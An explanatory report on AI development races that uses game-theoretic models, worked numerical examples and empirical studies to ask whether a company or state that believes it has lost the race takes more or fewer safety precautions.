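# Does believing an AI race is already lost change how actors trade speed for safety?

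## How racers trade speed for safety, and what makes a race look lost

In a technology race, companies or states compete to be first with a powerful technology or to stay ahead in it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the leading racers are a few American and Chinese companies, and both governments have a stake in the result. A racer can usually gain time by taking fewer precautions. It can test less, release sooner, or move its best engineers from safeguards to new abilities. How tempting this is ought to depend on whether the racer thinks the extra time will make a difference.

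At least one former official has said publicly that the United States could no longer win. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the country had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. "It is already over in my opinion," Chaillan said, according to Guy Faulconbridge of Reuters. Within two weeks Chaillan posted a correction on LinkedIn, which Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) reproduced. "I never said we lost," Chaillan wrote, explaining that the country would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up at once. Chaillan had resigned in protest at the slow pace of change in the US military, and someone who wants an institution to move faster has a reason to describe its race as nearly lost. More than four years later the top American model still led,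 though only by 2.7 percent, according to a Stanford University report quoted by Futurism.

What Chaillan said, what he believed and where the two countries stood could all differ. The same is true for every racer, and a racer chooses its precautions based on what it believes. If a company or government comes to believe it has lost, does it then take more care or less? And what does its rival do if it concludes that it has won?

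### Why precautions cost time

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that it is faster and easier to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) without regard for safety than to develop it safely. By AGI they mean AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh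 (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The time is for alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend) and for outside evaluators to check the result. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Others think much more slowdown is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The leader is the racer that is ahead, the laggard is the one behind, and the gap is the difference in capability between them. A leader can give up part of the gap to take precautions and still come first. Lifland would prefer a pause and a deal with China, but the fallback if China refused every deal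 would be to develop "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which amounts to using the whole gap for precautions. A laggard has no gap to use, so every week it gives to precautions puts it another week behind.

Actors usually give up precautions because they fear falling behind. A laboratory that pauses alone loses ground technically and commercially and does not achieve its wider safety aims, according to a report that Fudan University summarises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that one company's ad hoc decision to slow down is not enough, and that the industry needs verifiable pacing by all the frontier companies. The stakes look higher among states, where Rendall and colleagues expect that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

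Precautions can, however, bring benefits that partly offset the competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that job candidates have chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors then became interested in the same practices. This is a company's account of its own strategy. Even so, Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is very real and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The precautions relevant to this report are those without such offsetting benefits.

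### A worked example

How much a racer should give up for speed depends on how bad it would be to lose. Take some invented numbers. A racer's safety level runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and here it is simply the chance that the racer's technology works without disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to the racer. A disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus enmity, where enmity measures how bad that victory is for the racer: 0 if it loses nothing by it, 1 if the rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The value of the race to our racer is then

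(chance of winning × own safety) + (chance of losing × rival's safety × (1 − enmity)).

The racer and its rival both have a safety level of 0.9, and the racer has a 40% chance of winning. If the racer cuts its safety level to 0.8, that chance rises to 50%. Should it make the cut?

With enmity at 0.5, staying careful gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.63. Cutting safety gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.625, so staying careful is slightly better. With enmity at 1, the second term in each sum is zero because a rival's safe victory is worth nothing. Staying careful then gives 0.36 and cutting safety gives 0.40, so cutting is better. Cutting becomes the better choice once enmity rises above about 0.56.

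The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, and so is the danger: the cut raises the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 15% whatever the racer's enmity. It also raises the chance that our racer wins safely from 36% to 40%, and lowers the chance that the rival does from 54% to 45%. A racer with enmity 1 accepts the extra five points of disaster because to it a disaster is no worse than the rival's safe victory, so all that counts is its own gain of four points. (The example also holds the rival still. Formal models let both sides choose, and a rival that sees the cut may make one of its own.)

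Some officials talk as though enmity were close to 1. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a September 2026 speech quoted in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026). Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, which recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But a speech is weak evidence of how a government weighs outcomes. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it cared only about staying ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

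### Close, conceded and decided races

In a close race, either side could plausibly win with a little more speed. The worked example describes a close race, where a modest cut in safety raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The contest between American and Chinese models also looked close in September 2026, when Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). In a conceded race, one side believes it cannot win and acts on that belief. In a decided race, both sides regard the outcome as settled.

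"Close" describes the actual gap between racers, while "conceded" and "decided" describe what the racers believe. A race can therefore be both close and conceded if the laggard has misjudged the gap. The table lists the combinations of beliefs.

| | Laggard believes it can still win | Laggard believes it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leader believes it could still lose | Both have reason to hurry, as in a close race, whatever the true gap | Only the laggard thinks the race is over. If it acts on this the race is conceded, but the leader may go on hurrying |
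| Leader believes it has won | Only the leader thinks the race is over. It can afford more care while the laggard keeps pushing | Decided race: both regard the outcome as settled |

A leader that is sure of winning has a reason to keep safety high, because cutting it can't improve the leader's chance of winning. If the leader lowers its safety level from 0.9 to 0.8, the race's value to it also falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

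A race can still be dangerous when only one side thinks it is over. If the laggard has given up and the leader hasn't noticed, the leader keeps sacrificing safety to outrun a rival that has stopped. If the leader relaxes while the laggard still has hope, much of the danger comes from what the laggard does to catch up, and the leader's confidence may be mistaken.

Public statements are a poor guide to whether a race is close or nearly lost. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries talked about R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. American politicians treated it as a warning that the country might lose its lead. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated it as a sudden arrival. Liu and Widder argue that governments use such claims to justify spending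 and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that a race exists. A government may therefore call a race close, or nearly lost, because the claim helps it get a budget.

### Lost for which prize?

A racer can only lose a race for something, and people who talk about "the AI race" have different prizes in mind.

One prize is being first to a capability such as AGI. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". (Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.) A Chinese company that wanted only this prize might well conclude that it was losing. But China's developers are racing to make other kinds of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.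 Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

Lasting dominance is a larger prize, and being first may not secure it. Some writers think the first state with superintelligence could take over the world. But Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. The nuclear precedent, which the Lowy Institute discusses, is mixed. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. How final a defeat looks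 therefore depends on the rivalry as well as the technology. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor, a premise that *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls misleading. Some people in China also hold the winner-takes-all view, including an academic who called the race a "knockout game" (Zhou 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*).

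A race for market share has no finish line. According to Fortune (2025), Europe is so far behind in building large language models that it is unlikely to catch up. Yet Matthias Tauber of Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to companies that use AI, says in the same article that most of AI's value lies in how firms use it, and that Europe is still in contention there. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI industry into layers and finds that the leader varies by layer. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors, cloud computing and applications. The two sides are level in AI models.

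The choice of prize changes both parts of the calculation in the worked example, the chance of winning and enmity. Enmity changes because a company that comes second in a market can still make money, while a state that expects permanent domination by an enemy may see defeat as almost as bad as disaster. Two racers who both believe they have lost could therefore have quite different reasons for care.

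### No reason to cut corners, or nothing to lose

Even with the prize fixed, there are two opposite intuitions about a racer that has given up hope.

One possibility is that a racer who believes the race is lost has no reason to cut corners. A racer gives up precautions for speed, and speed is worthless if no amount of it will win. In the worked example, if the chance of winning is zero both before and after the cut, the racer's own safety level drops out of the calculation. Even the slightest drawback to recklessness, such as a fine or an accident at home, then makes care the better choice.

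The other is that it has no likely victories to put at risk. Suppose the same cut in safety, from 0.9 to 0.8, again raises the chance of winning by ten points, but the racer starts at 0% instead of 40%. At enmity 0.5, staying careful is worth 0.45 and cutting is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.485, so cutting is now the better choice. It was the worse choice for the racer at 40% because lower safety also spoils some of the victories that racer would have had anyway. This loses it 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, slightly more than the 0.035 that either racer gains from the extra chance of winning.

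Both sums are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about whether the cut adds a small chance of winning or none. People use "lost" for both situations. Chaillan's "already over", taken literally, means that no amount of speed would help. The correction included a call to wake up at once, which means that speed might still help.

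## How knowing the size of a lead changes the safety each side chooses

When rivals can respond to each other's safety cuts, predicting what they will do requires finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer gains by changing only its own. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found the equilibrium of a deliberately simple race, and several later models build on theirs. They solved it for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. A team can see that it is losing only in the last case.

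### The leader's safety when both sides can see the gap

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and picks a safety level. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The losers never build anything, so only the winner can cause a disaster. Safety levels and payoffs work as they did in the worked example, so a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus enmity.

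Capability and safety share a scale, so dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, the same as one extra unit of capability.

Suppose the gap between two teams is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader sets its safety at 0.6, the laggard can overtake by setting its own just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the laggard overtakes. If the leader instead sets its safety at 0.4, the laggard must go just under 0.2 to overtake. Winning that way is worth about 0.2, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than 0.4 if it is to keep its lead.

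The general rule follows in the same way. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth s − gap to the laggard and losing is worth s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking is the better of the two whenever s is greater than gap ÷ enmity. The leader therefore chooses

leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

More safety than this would lose it the race, and less would only add danger to a race it is already winning. (The laggard's safety in equilibrium is the leader's minus the gap, 0.2 in this example. That is just low enough that the leader can't relax any further.)

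Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions if there is any enmity between them. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions and the other team lets it win.

The laggard may stop competing while it could still win. With a gap of 0.6 and enmity of 0.5, it could beat a fully careful leader by cutting its safety to just below 0.4. But that victory would be worth less than 0.4 to the laggard, while the leader's safe victory would be worth 0.5 to it. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay written partly with Nuño Sempere, considers a developer in this position, who would rather see an enemy win than have either side accidentally produce an unfriendly AI. At enmity 1, no developer has that preference, and the laggard stops competing only when the gap reaches 1 and no cut in safety could win the race.

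### Knowing nothing, something or everything

To compare the three cases, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely. Capability usually decides the race when this range is wide, and corner-cutting usually decides it when the range is narrow. One example has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

*No team knows any capability, including its own.* With two teams, each has a 50% chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by half that amount (in general, by the cut divided by the maximum capability). At enmity 1, each extra victory is worth the team's safety level, which is at most 1. But the cut also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which is half the time, so the loss is half the cut. The gain never exceeds the loss,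 so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0. For any number of teams, the equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by (enmity × number of teams), capped at 1. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the actual state of AI research, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

*Each team knows only its own capability.* A weak team suspects it is behind and cuts corners, while a strong one can be more careful. In equilibrium, a team's safety is its capability divided by 1 + enmity × (number of teams − 1), which here is half its capability. A team with capability 2 takes full precautions, and a team with capability 0.5 has a safety level of 0.25. The more capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. The risk averages 33% over all pairs.

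When both sides know everything, including the gap between them, the leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap, because enmity is 1. The gap is below 1 in three-quarters of the pairs, so most leaders choose less than full safety, and the average risk is about 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". But the curse depends partly on which numbers one picks. The table applies their formulas to other cases.

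| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. As the range widens, risk falls faster when teams know only their own capability. That kind of race is dangerous when both teams are weak, and doubling the maximum capability cuts the chance of this to a quarter. A race in which all capabilities are known is dangerous when two teams are close, and the same doubling only roughly halves that chance.

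Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. Similarly, in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms moves its fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

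The 42% in the first row is an average over gaps of every size, so it doesn't show how the risk changes with the gap, which is the result that matters most for a race that looks lost. At enmity 1, two teams face a 90% risk of disaster if they learn they are 0.1 apart, but no risk if they learn they are 1 or more apart.

### Adding luck

These results lean on the rule that the better score wins for certain. Under that rule, a tiny cut in safety can turn sure defeat into sure victory, and this makes close races as dangerous as they could possibly be. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the payoffs and the score and replaced the rule with a logistic curve:

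chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score)),

where e is the constant 2.718 and m is decisiveness, meaning how surely a small advantage in performance turns into victory. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead in score of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager made this change because research involves luck. A racer with a lower score may find the right method first, especially when nobody knows which approach will work. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low in that case and high when the new technology is a further step along a known path. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they add that the 2013 predictions did not match what they saw. Top AI laboratories regularly published their results on capabilities, so they had a fair idea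 of how close they were to one another, yet they still invested significantly in safety.

With luck in the model, each racer cuts safety until the next small cut gains as much as it costs. The gain is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much better the racer's own victory is than its rival's. The cost is the damage to victories it would have had anyway. Setting the two equal gives, for each side,

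own safety = (1 − enmity) × rival's safety + 1 ÷ (m × own chance of losing),

again up to a maximum of 1. This is the model's first-order condition rearranged. When two racers are level, each has a 50% chance of losing and the condition shrinks to 2 ÷ (m × enmity). At enmity 0.9 that means a safety level of 0.04 if decisiveness is 50, 0.22 if it is 10 and 0.44 if it is 5. Below about 2.2, even two level racers take full precautions.

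For unequal racers, the two conditions must hold at the same time, and solving them takes a computer or a long calculation by hand. The figures below are new calculations from the paper's conditions, with decisiveness set to 10 and enmity to 0.9, and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
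| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 19% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | about 1 in 160,000 | near zero |

When both sides know the size of the lead, the leader raises its safety from 0.22 to 1 as the lead grows, because it becomes less likely to lose and gains very little by cutting safety further. The laggard chooses about as little safety when it has no hope of winning as when the two sides are level.

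Knowing that it is far behind doesn't make the laggard more careful, because the expected benefit and harm of cutting safety shrink together, and the balance between them barely changes. Under the logistic curve, when decisiveness is 10, cutting safety by 0.1 multiplies the laggard's small chance of winning by about 2.7, however far behind it is. The expected harm shrinks along with that chance because the laggard's own safety only matters if it wins. This supports the intuition that a hopeless racer has no likely victories to put at risk. The opposite intuition, that speed is worthless when it won't change the result, fits the leader here.

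The laggard's recklessness does little harm at a gap of 2 because the laggard almost never wins. It does more harm at a gap of 1, where the laggard wins one race in ten. The leader is nearly as careful as it can be at that gap, and about eight of the nine percentage points of risk that remain come from the races the laggard wins.

### When publicity is worse than secrecy

The same table shows why making capabilities public can either raise or lower the danger. The race is almost perfectly safe when racers discover a gap of 2, but very dangerous when they discover that they are level. Whether openness helps on average depends on how often each discovery happens and how strongly racers react to it.

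Emery-Xu and colleagues compared average risk under the three states of knowledge, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that, private knowledge was more dangerous, except when decisiveness was so low that nobody took risks in either case. They also proved that, at any level of decisiveness, racers who know nobody's capability, including their own, are never in more danger than racers who each know only their own.

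The switch at 6 comes from the close races. When decisiveness halves, two racers who know they are level double the safety they choose. A racer that doesn't know its rival's capability responds much less. Its rival could be anywhere in the range, and a bit more luck in the race hardly changes how many of those possible rivals a small cut in safety would let it overtake. As decisiveness falls, the public race therefore loses most of its danger much faster than the secret race does.

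Secrecy can also reduce safety, because a weak racer that can't see its rival's capabilities cuts corners in the hope that the rival is weak too. If it could see a strong rival far ahead, cutting corners would make little difference to the outcome, and the leader, who could also see the gap, would have no need to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify several Cold War races by whether capabilities were public and how large the gap was, though racers' false beliefs about each other played a large part in those cases.

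More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are secret or unknown, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, risk rises sharply at first, then in simulations falls slightly once decisiveness passes about 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude in their forum summary that openness about capabilities is good, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

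### How far the result depends on its assumptions

In both models, a racer's own low safety hurts it only if it wins. Suppose recklessness also carried a penalty, such as a fine, whether the racer won or lost. Holding the leader's safety fixed, the penalty needed to make the laggard in the table prefer full precautions is about 10% of the value of winning at a gap of 0, about 1% at a gap of 1, and less than a millionth at a gap of 2. A laggard certain of defeat therefore has so little reason to be reckless that almost any real-world drawback would outweigh it. The models show that hopelessness alone doesn't make a racer careful, but they don't show that hopeless racers will in fact be careless.

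Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to races run through a series of risky tests, in which the loser can also do damage. Overall safety becomes a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels, with the winner's level given between half and all of the weight. Average risk rises with the loser's share under all three states of knowledge. Each racer now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them, much as countries do too little to cut emissions. For two evenly matched racers at decisiveness 10 and enmity 0.9, giving the loser a 25% share cuts each side's safety from 0.22 to 0.17.

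The extended model also gives a racer that expects to lose a reason to be careful, because its precautions help make the rival's victory safe. This matters to it only if it gains something from that victory, so the result depends on enmity. With a gap of 2 again and a 25% share for the loser, a laggard at enmity 0.9 has only a small stake in the rival's safe victory, but it takes full precautions and the risk is close to zero. At enmity 1, it takes none, and the risk is 25% even though the leader is as careful as it can be. (These are again new calculations from the paper's payoffs.) Other models go further by giving every attempt its own risk of disaster.

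Both models also give the two sides the same enmity and let both know it. A leader that has to guess its rival's enmity can err in either direction. Under the 2013 rule, with a gap of 0.3, a leader that believes enmity is 0.5 will choose a safety level of 0.6. If the laggard's enmity is really 1, the laggard can overtake with a level just under 0.3, and the leader loses. If the leader instead believes enmity is 1 when it is 0.5, it keeps its lead but chooses a safety level of 0.3 when 0.6 would have been enough, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. A leader that cares most about winning will therefore tend to assume high enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a related difference between racers, assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to respond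 to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

In both models, a disaster can be no worse than the rival's total victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The chance of winning again follows a logistic curve. In one region of the model, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

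In this model, the laggard can come to prefer pausing if catastrophe can be worse than losing, but the leader prefers it even when catastrophe is less bad. In the most hostile setting plotted, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing and luck plays only a small part. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it pauses even if it regards catastrophe as no worse than losing. The laggard keeps racing unless catastrophe is nearly four times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between two evenly matched states, a mutual pause can hold once that ratio reaches about 1.6, but a state will pause while its rival races only if the ratio is about 9. The model lets states choose only between racing and pausing, which may exaggerate the contrast between leader and laggard.

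The assumption that each side chooses once is harder to fix. In a race that lasts for years, a leader that slows down may lose its lead, and a laggard that catches up may then slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, with no finish line or single prize. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and rises at a steady rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

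The paper studies two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms go at full speed for ever. In pacing, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader may hold back and let the safety threshold rise, and then both move forward together at a safe speed. Of the two, only racing can be an equilibrium when the danger is low and only pacing when it is high, while either can be at levels in between.

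The pacing pattern looks much like the one-shot result, with a careful leader and a hurrying laggard, but the leader's reasons are different. It is willing to wait because it expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, from the range of danger where both patterns are possible, a leader with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down. The leader races from the start because that gets it 0.3448, measured against its initial profits, while slowing to the speed of the safety threshold until the rival catches up and then racing again would get it 0.3396. The laggard also has a reason to hurry that is missing from the one-shot models. If it went more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all.

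Openness also works differently in a long race, because a firm that can see its rival's progress can respond to it. If firms' internal models stay hidden for a time before release, a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. At middling levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. This differs from the curse of too much information, which came from a model in which each team chooses its safety only once and can't respond to its rival's later choices.

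More openness isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop but can't restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they develop the technology only up to a definite point. If they detect a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A firm benefits from stopping without waiting only when detection becomes faster still.

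## Why some trailing competitors give up

In the one-shot models with a visible lead, a racer that loses faces no penalty for having cut corners, so a laggard with no hope of winning has no reason to ease off. But real racers also spend money, computing power and engineers' time that they can't recover if they lose, which can make a laggard give up. Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for the drop in effort when competitors are unequal and the weaker one sees little chance of winning.

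### When effort costs the same, win or lose

In the standard model of a contest, two racers each decide how much effort to pay for, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total. If one spends 0.3 and the other 0.1, the bigger spender wins three times in four. The equilibrium is

own effort = own prize² × rival's prize ÷ (own prize + rival's prize)²,

where "prize" means what winning is worth to that racer.

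If the prize is worth 1 to both racers, each spends 0.25 and wins half the time. If it is worth only 0.25 to one of them, that racer spends 0.04, the other cuts its spending to 0.16, and the total falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The stronger racer cuts back because spending 0.25 instead of 0.16 would now raise its chance of winning only from 80% to 86%. That increase is worth about 0.06 to it, less than the extra 0.09 it would spend. The example also applies to a racer with worse technology, since one that values the prize at 1 but pays four times as much for each unit of effort would also choose 0.04 units.

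This assumes the leader knows its rival is weak. A leader that wrongly thinks the two sides are level will spend 0.25. If the laggard foresees this, its best response is to spend nothing, because even the smallest effort would cost more than the added chance of winning is worth. The laggard then gives up, while the leader still spends as much as it would in a close race.

A leader that knows its rival is weak may deliberately push it to quit. If the leader can commit to an effort of 0.25 before the laggard chooses, the laggard quits and the leader's net payoff is 0.75. If both choose at the same time, the leader's net payoff is only 0.64. A strong leader may therefore press on or relax, depending on whether the laggard can see its effort before choosing its own.

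### Small leads that end a race

In longer races, a trailing competitor may quit while it still has a good chance of winning. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied two firms that pay a running cost to search for the same invention. A firm's chance of finding it at any moment rises with its experience. One firm searching alone would expect a profit, but if both searched until the end, both would expect a loss. In the model, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out at once.

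The follower decides to give up by working backwards. If both firms carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying profitable even against a rival. The leader would then never leave, and the follower would face a loss. The follower might still get the invention by luck, but it could never become the favourite. Because it can foresee the loss, it has no reason to pay for the early months.

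Followers have more reason to stay in the race if they can leapfrog the leader. When the invention needs a preliminary discovery, a lucky follower can make that discovery first and may drive the leader out. Depending on the costs and odds, the follower may quit at the start, quit after a certain date, or stay unless the leader makes the discovery too early.

Leapfrogging is also possible when firms learn of each other's progress after a delay. In another version of the race, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period without knowing what its rival is doing in that period. Taking two steps costs more than twice as much as taking one. A follower that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period. If two firms are level near the finish, both take two steps per period.

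With a gap of a single step, neither firm can afford to be predictable. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 0.8 and two steps cost 2. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader never sprinted, the follower would sprint and tie. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money. In equilibrium the leader sprints 60% of the time and the follower quits 76% of the time. (The costs are invented; the percentages follow from the paper's conditions.)

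In this model, a larger prize makes firms that are level or one step apart compete harder and for longer, but even a huge prize doesn't bring back a follower that is two steps behind. The delay in seeing a rival's progress matters more, because as it shrinks towards zero, even the slightest gap makes the follower quit. AI developers keep new models to themselves for a time before release, so a follower can still hope to catch up.

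### Leaders that relax and leaders that press on

A leader can slow down once its rival has quit, but may have reason to go faster if the rival is only discouraged. Two papers suggest that racers try hardest when they are close, so a growing lead gives both sides less reason to hurry. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which research involves luck and rivals respond to each other as the race unfolds. The leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise finds that the leader in a two-stage race does more research, and that both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

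A trailing competitor does not always give up in a race without a finish line, according to Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*. In the paper's model, two firms keep innovating, and a firm's lead is how many more innovations it has introduced than its rival. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to outstrip its rival and make its lead last. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting out of reach.

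Hörner's leader has much the same motive as the contest leader that committed to spending 0.25: both work hard now so that the rival will be less of a threat later. This is bad news for anyone who hopes that a comfortable lead will pay for precautions, because the leader may prefer to widen the gap until its rival loses heart. (It may also try to discourage the rival more cheaply by exaggerating its lead, as Soviet leaders did with their missiles.)

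### Do people give up in practice?

The best-known field evidence of discouragement comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) compared professionals' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When Woods played, the other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament, a small difference in a four-round event that takes around 280 strokes.

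According to Kellogg Insight, the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, which suggests that the other golfers were responding to how beatable he looked at the time. Brown also found no evidence that they took riskier shots, as a trailing competitor might, and concluded that they simply tried less hard.

Later studies cast doubt on whether the effect exists. *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014) argues that Brown's statistical design was faulty and that correcting it leaves no evidence of a superstar effect. *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* reports little robust evidence of an effect in men's and women's golf or alpine skiing. Golf may also be a poor test of discouragement, because tournaments pay prize money for many places below first, so a golfer who can't beat Woods still has a reason to try. A company that can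 earn money from second place has a similar reason to keep competing.

Laboratory races resemble the models more closely, because the experimenter sets the gap and the prize. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, unless the followers were far behind. If followers were giving up, the race should have turned into a monopoly as the gap widened, but it didn't. Level competitors invested more near the finish, but people generally invested more as they progressed, so being level may have had little to do with it.

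A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), did find that average effort was highest when players were tied. Together, the two experiments give some support to the idea that close races are intense. But Zizzo's results are evidence against the idea that laggards reliably quit, so a leader that counts on its rival giving up is relying on the less supported part of the theory.

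### Less effort is not the same as more care

Even a trailing competitor that does become discouraged won't necessarily become safer. The contest and patent-race models include only effort spent on winning, and neither the golfers nor the laboratory subjects had precautions to cut. A discouraged AI company might slow its research and keep its safety team, or it might dismiss the safety team first to save money.

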